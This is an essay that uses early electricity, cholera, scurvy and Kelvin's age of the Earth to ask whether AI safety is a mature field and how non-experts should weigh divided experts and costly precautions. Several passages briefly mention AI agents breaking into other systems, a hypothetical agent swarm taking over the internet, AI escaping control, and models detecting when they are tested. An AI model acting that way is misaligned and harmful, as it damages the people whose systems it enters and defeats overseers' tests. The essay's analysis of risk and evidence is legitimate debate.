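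Karl Popper, writing in the same volume, rejected Kuhn's view that a science normally has one dominant theory. He pointed out that at least three kinds of theory about matter had competed since antiquity, and that their supporters had argued fruitfully throughout. Popper thought Kuhn's scheme fitted astronomy fairly well, but not the study of matter or biology since Darwin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, scholars still dispute whether any revolution in science has strictly matched Kuhn's description. If Popper is right, rival theories don't show that a science is immature.

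### Shocks and lightning rods

On 11 October 1745, Ewald von Kleist discovered in Pomerania that he could store electricity in a glass vessel of water, according to *Kleist vs. Musschenbroek*. He wrote to other German experimenters, but those who tried couldn't repeat his result. Linda Hall Library's *Ewald Jurgen von Kleist* explains that he hadn't told them to hold the bottle in one hand while charging it, because he didn't know that this mattered. In January 1746 Pieter van Musschenbroek, working independently in Leiden, happened to hold his jar too. Distillations' *Leyden Jar Battery* quotes his report of a shock so violent that "my whole body was shaken".

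Experimenters therefore knew that the Leyden jar stored electricity, and that it could hurt them, before anyone could say why the hand was necessary. Franklin worked that out over the next few years. The glass keeps the electricity inside the jar from reaching the outer surface, which loses as much electricity as the inside gains, and the hand lets that electricity flow away.

But the experimenters who invented the Leyden jar did have a theory. Kuhn argues that they tried to bottle electricity because they thought it was a fluid, and that someone exploring at random might never have invented the jar. Although their theory couldn't explain much of what electricians had already observed, it led them to the right experiment.

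The lightning rod also came from a theory that was partly wrong. According to Physics Today (2006), Franklin expected a sharp metal point to draw the electricity silently out of a cloud before lightning could strike. If lightning struck anyway, he expected the rod to carry it safely into the ground. Most experts now think that rods work only in the second way.

This mistake affected his design. The first rods, installed in Philadelphia in 1752, ended in thin needles. Builders hooked the sections together loosely and sometimes ran them down the inside of a wall. That would have been fine for a silent discharge, which usually carries less than a few hundred millionths of an ampere. A lightning strike carries tens of thousands of amperes, roughly a hundred million times as much, and can make a loose joint explode and set fire to the wall. Physics Today says the early rods could have been disastrous.

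Franklin admitted doubts about his explanation of how points worked, but he didn't think a builder needed to resolve them. He wrote that people know china will break if they drop it, even if they can't say why it falls. In 1753 he asked newspaper readers to send him reports of what lightning did to buildings. Reports over the following years showed that rods protected houses, but that strikes had also melted the points, pulled the links apart and dug furrows in the ground. His 1762 design used thick, continuous rods on the outside of the building with a deeper connection to the earth. Modern lightning codes are based on it.

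Experts disagreed about lightning rods throughout this period. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the leading electrician in France, opposed grounded rods for the rest of his life. He emphasized the death of Georg Richmann, who was killed by lightning in St Petersburg in August 1753 while studying a storm with an ungrounded rod. Nollet was wrong about well-grounded rods but right that badly grounded ones were dangerous. Despite the dispute, people knew enough about lightning to protect a steeple.

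### Remedies that worked for the wrong reasons

In the 1840s most British health reformers believed that miasma, or foul air from rotting matter, caused cholera. Edwin Chadwick, the most influential of them, therefore wanted sewage removed from people's homes. His officials flushed London's sewers into the Thames, from which several companies supplied drinking water. The cholera epidemic of 1848–49 killed about 14,000 people in London, and the flushing probably made it worse.

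The doctor John Snow thought that people swallowed whatever caused cholera. In 1854 he compared houses in the same streets of south London that bought water from different companies. One company had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage, and the other had not. Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 315 among the second's. He didn't know what the harmful substance was, and most medical authorities were unconvinced.

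Parliament paid for new sewers after the hot summer of 1858, when the stench of the Thames became unbearable. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette designed them to remove the smell by carrying sewage far downstream, which also kept the cholera bacterium out of the drinking water. London's last large epidemic, in 1866, was concentrated in the East End, where the new system wasn't finished. Robert Koch didn't identify the bacterium until the 1880s.

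Reformers who believed the miasma theory supported flushing filth into the river, which spread cholera, and also building the sewers that helped to stop it. They could see that filthy districts had more cholera, which was true and useful, but nothing in their theory implied that putting filth in the river was dangerous.

The history of scurvy shows that people can also lose a remedy they don't understand. In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, took 12 sailors with scurvy, fed them all the same diet, and gave each pair a different treatment: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater, a paste of garlic and spices, or oranges and lemons. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men who had eaten it was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. The pair who drank cider improved slightly.

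Lind thought scurvy came from damp air blocking perspiration, so he had no reason to suspect that fresh fruit contained something the body needs. He recommended preserving the juice by heating it until it thickened, which destroys most of the vitamin C. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

In the 1860s the navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes. Many doctors thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and limes are at least as acidic as lemons. But limes contain much less vitamin C, and the navy's way of processing and storing the juice destroyed much of that. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then a British Arctic expedition suffered badly from scurvy in 1875–76, despite carrying lime juice. Some doctors decided tainted tinned meat was the cause, and scurvy broke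 out again on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition in the early 1900s. Lind's trial should have made people doubt the acid theory, since neither vinegar nor sulphuric acid had cured anyone.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth. He assumed that it had begun as hot rock at a uniform temperature and had been cooling ever since by conduction, with no new source of heat. Miners knew that rock gets hotter with depth. As the Earth cools, this increase becomes more gradual, so its present rate shows how long the cooling has lasted:

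t = T² / (π × κ × G²)

Here t is the age, T is how much hotter the rock was at the start than the surface is now, κ is how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is how fast the temperature rises with depth. Kelvin used about 7,000°F for T, 400 square feet per year for κ and 1°F per 50 feet for G, which gives about 98 million years, the figure he published. He gave a range of 20 to 400 million to allow for errors in the measurements, and by 1897 he had narrowed it to 20 to 40 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

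Many geologists had thought the Earth was much older, but they had no calculation to match Kelvin's, and some cut their estimates to fit his. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found the main flaw in his calculation. If hot material deep in the Earth can move, it carries heat upwards and keeps the rock near the surface warm for far longer, so the Earth could be billions of years old. Radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered the following year, turned out to be another source of heat.

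Kelvin used a well-established, shared theory of heat conduction, and he did the sums correctly. His range allowed for errors in the numbers he put into the formula but not for the possibility that the formula didn't describe the Earth. A shared theory therefore doesn't make a long-range estimate reliable when nobody knows enough about what is inside the thing being studied.

### What people learned early

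With electricity, cholera and scurvy, people first learned about effects they could produce or observe repeatedly, dangers that had already hurt somebody, and remedies whose results they could see within days or, at most, a few years. They took much longer to discover the mechanisms. Without these, they didn't know the limits of their remedies, such as how thick a lightning rod had to be, where it was safe to put sewage, or which fruit to buy.

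These examples make early science look better than it was, because people remember the remedies that worked. Doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, and many were as sure of bleeding as Lind was of oranges. In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis counted what happened to patients with pneumonia and found that bleeding did far less good than its supporters claimed. Lind, Snow and Louis all compared groups of people and counted the results, which doesn't require a theory of the disease. A remedy that nobody has tested this way deserves much less trust, whether or not its supporters have a theory.

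### Is AI safety a field of this kind?

In 2011, *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* called AI as a whole "a field without a paradigm". It argued that researchers followed incompatible programmes, chose questions to suit the methods they already liked, and made progress only in short bursts within narrow areas. Within a few years most of the field had adopted deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and progress became much faster. The criticism may have been fair in 2011, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting the next fifteen years.

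AI safety still has some of the problems that Kuhn described, including that its members don't fully agree on what the field is. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers defining the field simply, as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but the paper argues that in practice they treat some research that fits it as marginal or as part of another field. For example, a project to stop a hiring program from discriminating against women fits the definition, but many people would call it AI ethics.

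Researchers also use "alignment" to mean different things. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), groups that share the word often have different motives and study different problems. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud. One researcher may say the chatbot is now better aligned, because it does what the developers want more often. Another may say we learn nothing about alignment from the training, because she wants to know what the system would do if it could escape human control.

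The lack of an agreed measure of success is probably a bigger problem. In most of machine learning, researchers show that a method works by getting a higher score. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety research instead aims to make sure that certain things never happen. It argues that a claim of safety needs much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, set out in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper also calls for full openness about methods, systematic attempts to make the system fail, and very cautious conclusions. These standards are sensible, but the fact that a paper was still arguing for them in July 2026 suggests that not all safety researchers follow them.

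Interpretability researchers, who look inside neural networks, have trouble even with their basic concepts. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes an imaginary researcher who discovers entropy without knowing thermodynamics. He finds that it rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Thermodynamics explains both increases, but he concludes that he is looking at several unrelated things under one label. The essay suggests that interpretability researchers may be making the same kind of mistake when a part of a network seems to respond to unrelated things.

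The essay also mentions a test of these methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording took a simulated chip that could run early video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped only *Donkey Kong* from running. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in a brain might conclude that she had found the *Donkey Kong* cells, but these transistors did simple operations that had nothing to do with the game itself.

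Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that his field inherited almost all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. In 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what a brain cell does by looking for the images that made it most active, and interpretability researchers now do the same with artificial neurons. Researchers also switch off part of a network to see what stops working, as neuroscientists do by cooling part of a brain.

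Sharkey says the subject has also gone through a normal scientific cycle. Researchers began by studying single neurons, but found that many responded to several unrelated things. One explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron has to help represent several. In 2022 and 2023 several groups used an existing technique, sparse dictionary learning, to separate a network's activity into a larger number of "features" that were easier to interpret.

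This solved part of the problem and created others. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, as "dog" might split into breeds, so it is unclear which features the network uses. Researchers also lack a satisfactory definition of a feature. Attempts to use features for practical tasks have had mixed results, and Sharkey thinks the approach entered a crisis in 2025.

A crisis of this kind is some evidence that the field has shared standards, because researchers without them would find it hard to agree that a popular method was disappointing. But Sharkey concedes that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. He also says that the paradigm interpretability inherited hasn't helped neuroscience make much progress, so a field can have a paradigm that isn't a good one.

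Researchers from rival organisations agree on a good deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a joint account of what the field has yet to solve, written by a group that included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, MIT and Harvard. Electricians in the 1730s would have struggled to write such an account, since they didn't agree on which effects a theory had to explain. But the agreement has limits. One proposal, discussed in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is to judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical safety tasks. One objection is that simpler methods, which don't look inside the model, will often do better on these tasks, so researchers will drop work that might have led to real understanding.

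Kuhn says that some new fields, such as biochemistry, skip the early stage because they grow out of sciences that are already mature. AI safety similarly took its networks, training methods and statistics from machine learning, so any competent group with enough computing power can try to repeat a published experiment. People with very different views about extinction accept many of the results, including that models can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. Safety institutes and conferences are weaker evidence that the field is mature. Kuhn thought that specialist journals and societies usually came with a first paradigm in the pure sciences, but not in fields such as medicine that exist to meet a social need, and AI safety exists because people are worried about harm.

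Masterman's description of a field with several paradigms seems to fit AI safety best. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse requests or study their internal workings can all make progress, but nobody knows how to combine their results to tell whether a much more capable system would be safe. Masterman warned that researchers in new fields can start copying each other before anyone has checked that their method suits the subject, and that computers make this copying easy to mistake for science. An example would be a safety benchmark that every company reports but that doesn't measure safety.

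AI safety researchers' knowledge also resembles what people knew about electricity in the 1750s. The researchers can reliably produce certain failures, and they have seen AI agents break into other companies' systems. They have partial remedies, such as filters that block many harmful requests, but can't say exactly when these will fail. An expert's claim that nobody has solved alignment is therefore much better supported than her estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, which is like Kelvin's calculation but has no formula behind it.

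### Is immaturity a reason to worry?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that disagreement among AI experts should make people more worried. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine will behave, so AI must be an immature field.

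They accept that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because nobody could build one without understanding in detail how it worked. They say AI is different because companies grow their systems through training and don't understand how those systems work. They ask the reader to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs without knowing why they exploded. If two thirds of the most eminent physicists warned of a disaster and the rest laughed at them, the disagreement wouldn't comfort anybody.

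Yudkowsky and Soares say that disagreement doesn't establish their book's thesis, and that readers should mostly judge the arguments for themselves. The two-thirds figure presumably refers to the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried, and Yann LeCun is not. Three people are too few to show how opinion divides in a field.

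Their contrast with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. They say that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe. That is surely true, but it concerns what happens if people use a weapon designed to destroy cities. Experts disagreed for decades about whether such a war would happen, even though the physics was mature. Many disagreements about AI are also about what companies and governments will do, and a better theory of neural networks wouldn't settle them. Climate scientists, too, disagreed for decades about how much the Earth would warm, even though the physics of their field was well established.

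Disagreement can still be evidence that a field is immature. Suppose someone starts out thinking that AI is equally likely to be a mature or an immature field, and that experts disagree this much three times as often in immature fields as in mature ones. Learning that AI experts disagree this much should raise her confidence that the field is immature from 50% to 75%. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% for an immature field and 2% for a mature one, her overall estimate rises only a little on these invented figures, from 6% to 8%.

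Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can build powerful machines before they understand them, but this is less unusual than their comparison makes it seem. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water from a mine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such engines could be. Boiler explosions killed many people in that time, but engineers could learn from them, as Franklin did from damaged rods. Like the case for a halt, the argument from immaturity is strongest if the first serious AI failure would leave nobody to learn from it. That depends on how powerful AI is likely to become, and we can't infer that from disagreement among experts.

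The argument also creates a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. They compare AI research to alchemy, but if nobody has a good theory of how AI systems come to have goals, they don't have one either. Their prediction that everyone would die is a confident claim about machines that don't exist yet, and Kelvin was overconfident even though he had a better theory and real measurements.

They could reply that predicting failure takes less knowledge than predicting success. Someone in 1600 who knew no chemistry could have correctly predicted that an alchemist wouldn't turn lead into gold, because there are many ways to fail. Similarly, developers who don't understand their systems are unlikely to give them exactly the right goals. This is a reasonable argument for expecting alignment to go wrong with present methods. It supports the prediction of extinction less well, because extinction is one particular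 kind of failure, just as explosions were only a few of the alchemists' failures.

Confident optimists have the same problem, and it may affect their estimates more. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 95% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. Each accepts a 30% chance that their reasoning contains a mistake like Kelvin's, and each would say 10% without that reasoning. The pessimist's estimate falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 70%. The optimist's rises to 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3%, thirty times the original. The result depends heavily on the 10%. If both would fall back on 1% instead, the optimist's new estimate would be only about 0.4%, still roughly four times the original.

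## How should a non-expert judge and act when experts are divided?

A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed has to reach a verdict, even though she couldn't have designed the bridge. People who read about AI have a similar problem, but they don't have to reach a verdict on the whole subject. They can remain unsure how likely extinction is and still decide which claims to believe and which precautions to support.

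In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert more than another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and reputation among colleagues, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A dispute from September 2026 shows how much each kind can help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Gary Marcus replied that people should heavily discount the warning but not ignore it, and that it was absurd to call the whole internet vulnerable. World Journal's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, which summarises a *Guardian* article, adds that a British government institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model and found that it could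 break into small, weakly defended systems on its own.

### Testing the experts

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can check it too. Whether AI agents could keep control of millions of hijacked computers is esoteric. But an outsider can see that the institute tested an existing model, while Amodei was talking about the next year. She can also see that Marcus's reassurance is conditional, because he said such an attack was hard to imagine unless the AI laboratories were extremely negligent. OpenAI's failure to notice the Hugging Face break-in weakens that reassurance.

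An outsider can also watch how experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this is a delicate test, because a practised speaker can seem better informed than he is. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, writes that many people who worry about AI belong to an odd subculture and talk at great length, while Jensen Huang has media training and a stylish leather jacket, but that neither fact bears on who is right.

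Counting the experts on each side helps only if they think for themselves. Once you know that one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance she agrees if the claim is true) / (chance she agrees if it is false)

A guru's devoted follower is equally likely to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the follower's opinion adds no evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Amodei's scenario is a realistic danger. If she thinks an Anthropic employee would back his employer 90% of the time whether or not the danger is realistic, his support should leave her estimate at 10%. But suppose she thinks a regular critic of such warnings would take this one seriously 60% of the time if the danger is realistic and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the critic does take it seriously, her estimate should rise to 25%.

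Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are critics of this kind. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they call Amodei's wording somewhat hyperbolic but say that his claim isn't obviously impossible and deserves study. This is much weaker than a prediction of the attack, but it is more informative than the same statement from one of Amodei's colleagues.

Credentials are less helpful in this dispute. A reader can use them to decide whom to ask, but most of those people haven't answered. The question is mostly about network security, while Marcus is a cognitive scientist and Amodei runs an AI company. Narayanan has taught network security at Princeton, and five years ago he was already telling students that cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor say that security researchers have the right skills to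 study Amodei's claim but don't seem to think it is worth their time.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because outsiders can often check a prediction that they couldn't have made. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, everyone will know in September 2027 whether the internet still works. If it does, Amodei won't necessarily have been wrong, since he said only that AI might take over the internet. Testing whether AI agents can break into well-defended systems by then would be more informative.

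Researchers can't wait to see whether humanity goes extinct before scoring forecasts of extinction, so they have tried rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers instead. This worked well for questions such as the effects of Covid policies. But *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that forecasters can score well by staying close to the last published median when there is little evidence. Their answers would then move closer together without becoming more accurate.

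Applying Goldman's tests may itself take expertise, because a layperson may not notice when a clever rebuttal misses the point. This is a serious problem when a dispute is close, and Goldman calls his own conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". In the internet dispute, the evidence still seems good enough to support a modest view that a takeover of the whole internet within a year is unlikely, that attacks on weakly defended systems are much more likely, and that security researchers should look into the larger danger.

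### Everybody has interests

Money can affect experts' conclusions even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

AI companies have interests on both sides of the debate about risk. Warnings bring them attention, and strict rules could keep out smaller competitors. Elon Musk has called the recent warnings a "psyop", and Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. Yoshua Bengio replies that a slowdown is against the interests of companies that are about to sell shares to the public. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues more bluntly that if the warnings are a marketing attempt, they are a massive failure.

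AI laboratories also gain from light regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Leading the Future, which funds candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want to regulate it, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the group launched with more than $100 million.

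Campaigners and critics have something to gain too. Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects newly rich AI lab employees to put a lot of money into AI safety politics, and says that the few organisations able to receive it have every incentive to protect their position. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their argument that AI is a normal technology into a book. Singal, who defends people in the AI safety movement against ridicule, discloses that he knows some of them and donates to effective altruism.

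A reader who ignored everyone with a stake in AI would have almost nobody left to listen to. It is more useful to ask what each person's interests would lead them to say, and to give more weight to what they say against those interests. For example, Robert O'Callahan says he enjoyed his work on AI chips at Google but resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that laboratories discourage their current staff from discussing extinction in public, which would be strange if such talk were marketing.

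This is good evidence that the people who resign are sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the public debate has mostly overlooked this possibility, as if the people raising the alarm must be brilliant and the only question were whether they are honest.

In The Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz raises a different worry about interests. She says technology executives, with their fortunes and bunkers, may think they are safer than they are, and that the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions. She compares the executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. Even if every executive estimated the risk without bias, the fact that other people carry most of it would be a reason not to let executives alone decide how much is acceptable.

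### Splitting the question

No one is an expert on every part of the risk from AI, so a reader can judge it better by splitting the question up and asking who knows about each part.

| Part of the question | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|
| What will AI systems be able to do in five years? | Machine-learning researchers, and forecasters with good records on AI |
| Will the systems do what their developers intend? | Alignment researchers |
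| Could they help someone make a dangerous pathogen? | Biologists and biosecurity specialists |
| Could they break into power grids or banks? | Security specialists and the engineers who run those systems |
| Would companies and governments respond in time? | Political scientists, economists and historians |

WIRED did something like this for a panel described in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, discussed how tools that help scientists plan experiments could also reduce the time and skill needed to make a pathogen. Heidy Khlaaf discussed nuclear operations, and Natalie Foster, a co-founder of the Economic Security Project, discussed jobs. The panellists disagreed about AI's future, but most thought safeguards weren't keeping pace with the technology.

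The parts still depend on each other. According to World Journal, RAND doesn't think AI could directly cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. But this assumes that defence officials won't connect AI to those systems. An engineer can explain how the safeguards work, but someone who studies governments is better placed to say whether officials will keep them. AI could also increase the risk indirectly, for example by spreading false information that convinces leaders an attack is coming.

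A reader who has split up the question can therefore reach firmer views on some parts than on the whole. She might be confident that alignment is unsolved and fairly confident that AI will keep improving, but have no idea whether governments would react in time. These separate judgments are more useful than a single percentage because she can see from them what news should change her mind.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

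People often have to act before the experts agree. To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, a reader needs to know how likely the loss is (p), how large it would be (L), what fraction of the risk the precaution removes (r) and what it costs (c). Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, so the precaution saves prL on average. It is worth taking if this is more than it costs:

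prL > c, or p > c / (rL)

Suppose the loss is 10,000 and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, so that rL is 1,000. If it costs 1, it is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%. If it costs 200, the risk has to be above 20%. Three experts who put the risk at 1%, 10% and 25% would then reach these conclusions:

| Estimate of the risk | Expected saving | Precaution that costs 1 | Precaution that costs 200 |
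|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 10% | 100 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 25% | 250 | Worth it | Worth it |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest why experts who disagree widely about the risk can agree on cheap measures but not on expensive ones. As in the earlier flood insurance example, they would disagree only about measures that cost between 10 and 250.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, an optimist about AI, debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who is very worried about it. According to Rikki Schlott, in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, they agreed that governments should regulate AI. But Etzioni also said he was terrified of what politicians would do out of fear, so the two might well disagree about a particular law.

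Experts can also disagree about whether a precaution works. If an expert thinks it removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk, rL falls to 1, and the precaution isn't worth taking at a cost of 1 even if disaster is certain. If she thinks it would increase the risk, she should oppose it even if it is free. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would increase the risk.

Values affect the calculation too. Someone who counts every person who might ever be born will choose a much larger L than someone who counts only people alive today. Others may object to the idea that a large enough benefit can outweigh a loss of freedom. This is one reason people can have very different attitudes to the same percentage. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she said her 15% estimate of the chance of doom made her a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they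 would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower.

The formula is easier to apply to pandemics, because people have better estimates of the costs. AI as Normal Technology cites a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. The world economy then produced about $11,000 per person, so a 5% loss would be about $550 per person. If preparation halved the risk, spending $2 would be worthwhile at any annual risk above about 0.7%, even without counting the 50 to 80 million deaths in the report's scenario. Covid arrived within months, but governments have still funded only a fraction of the preparation needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main cause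 is that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation.

Private decisions are different, because one person can do very little about the risk from AI. The Irish Times asks whether there is any point in paying into a pension if there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Suppose €100 saved now will be worth €200 at retirement. A 10% chance that nobody will be alive to spend it lowers its expected value only to €180. The saver has a 90% chance of growing old, and would then probably regret having no pension.

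### "We can't know, so it will be fine"

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which he took to mean that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thought that people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to imagine than a complicated world that works.

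Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander imagined astronomers seeing a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would hardly be a reason to relax.

Alexander considered three ways to rescue the argument. The first was that new inventions have never wiped out humanity, so AI probably won't either. But someone could also say that more intelligent human species have tended to replace less intelligent ones, which suggests the opposite. The second was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. But that figure depends on how someone divides up the outcomes, and listing more ways for humanity to survive would make extinction look less likely. The third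 was that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compared this to saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet done the studies.

These are good replies, but Alexander's own rule has a similar problem. He says someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50% chance. A person who knew nothing about AI would then give extinction, a golden age and nothing much changing a 50% chance each, which adds up to more than 100%. Knowing nothing about a claim is no more reason to give it 50% than to give it zero.

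Cowen's case also rests on more than uncertainty. He said that AI's benefits would considerably outweigh its harms and that it could help with other existential risks. He supported alignment research and had funded some of it. Most importantly, he denied that people could choose to keep the world as it was. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, international cooperation on AI was out of reach, and waiting would let China take the lead. If the results of developing AI and of waiting are both uncertain, uncertainty alone is not a reason to avoid developing it.

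None of Alexander's three readings covers that argument, which is the strongest part of Cowen's essay. But it relies on predictions about China, international cooperation and the benefits of AI. Cowen could say that these are short-term predictions, which he thinks people can make, but then people can also make short-term predictions about AI's dangers. *Response to Tyler Cowen* gives the example of an engineer who can warn that a nuclear reactor's design could cause a meltdown without knowing how nuclear power will change civilisation. AI researchers have no theory as reliable as reactor physics, but Cowen's history of the printing press doesn't refute their technical arguments.

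### "We can't rule it out, so stop at any price"

The opposite mistake is to argue that because nobody can rule out extinction, people should prevent it whatever they must sacrifice. This amounts to making L infinite in the formula, which lowers the threshold c/(rL) to zero. Even a one-in-a-billion risk would then justify any sacrifice that reduced it even slightly.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. One problem is that such arguments can support the opposite conclusion equally well. There may be a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will need advanced AI to survive a future plague. Stopping AI would then also risk infinite loss, and we couldn't use the formula to decide which risk to avoid.

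This objection works against people who rely on tiny probabilities, but not against someone who puts the risk at 10%, since people routinely take precautions against much smaller dangers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt because it expects superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, not because it can't rule one out, so a critic has to show what is wrong with its reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such estimates have no sound basis still applies, but it also applies to an estimate of zero.

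We have at least some reason to take superintelligence more seriously than an alien invasion. In the discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*, a sceptic says there is no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. One reply is that it is much more likely during a decade in which AI has already surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. This distinguishes AI from dangers that somebody has merely imagined, though it doesn't give us a probability.

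### Choosing without a probability

Suppose a government doesn't trust any estimate of the risk. It can still compare how each policy would turn out in different circumstances. Here is another invented example, in which higher numbers are better:

| Policy | AI stays under control | AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | −100 |
| Strengthen society's defences | 2 | −70 |
| Stop AI development | −30 | −10 |

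In both columns, stronger defences are better than changing nothing, so the government can choose between those two options without estimating the risk. Stronger defences do some good even if AI stays under control, which is the main appeal of the resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

But the table doesn't show whether the government should go further and stop AI development. On these numbers, stopping is better than strengthening defences only if the chance that AI escapes control is above about 35%. The government could instead choose the policy with the least bad worst case, which doesn't require a probability. That rule favours stopping, because −30 is better than −70, but it would do so even if the chance of escape were one in a billion, so it again leads to stopping AI regardless of what is lost.

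It is often better to pay for information before making an irreversible choice. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model that it could never recall. Publishing it would bring a gain of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. An expert who sees a 5% chance of danger expects an average gain of 4.5 and would publish. An expert who sees a 20% chance expects an average loss of 12 and would not publish.

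Now suppose a test costs 1 and always shows whether the model is dangerous. If the company publishes only after a good result, the first expert expects a gain of 8.5 and the second expects a gain of 7. Both would pay for the test, even though they disagree about what to do without it. On these figures, anyone who put the chance of danger between 1% and 90% would also pay for it.

Real tests aren't this good, especially when models can detect that they are being tested. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, the first expert would still want it. The second wouldn't, because she would refuse to publish the model even if it passed. Better tests can therefore help people agree on what to do even if their estimates of the risk still differ widely.

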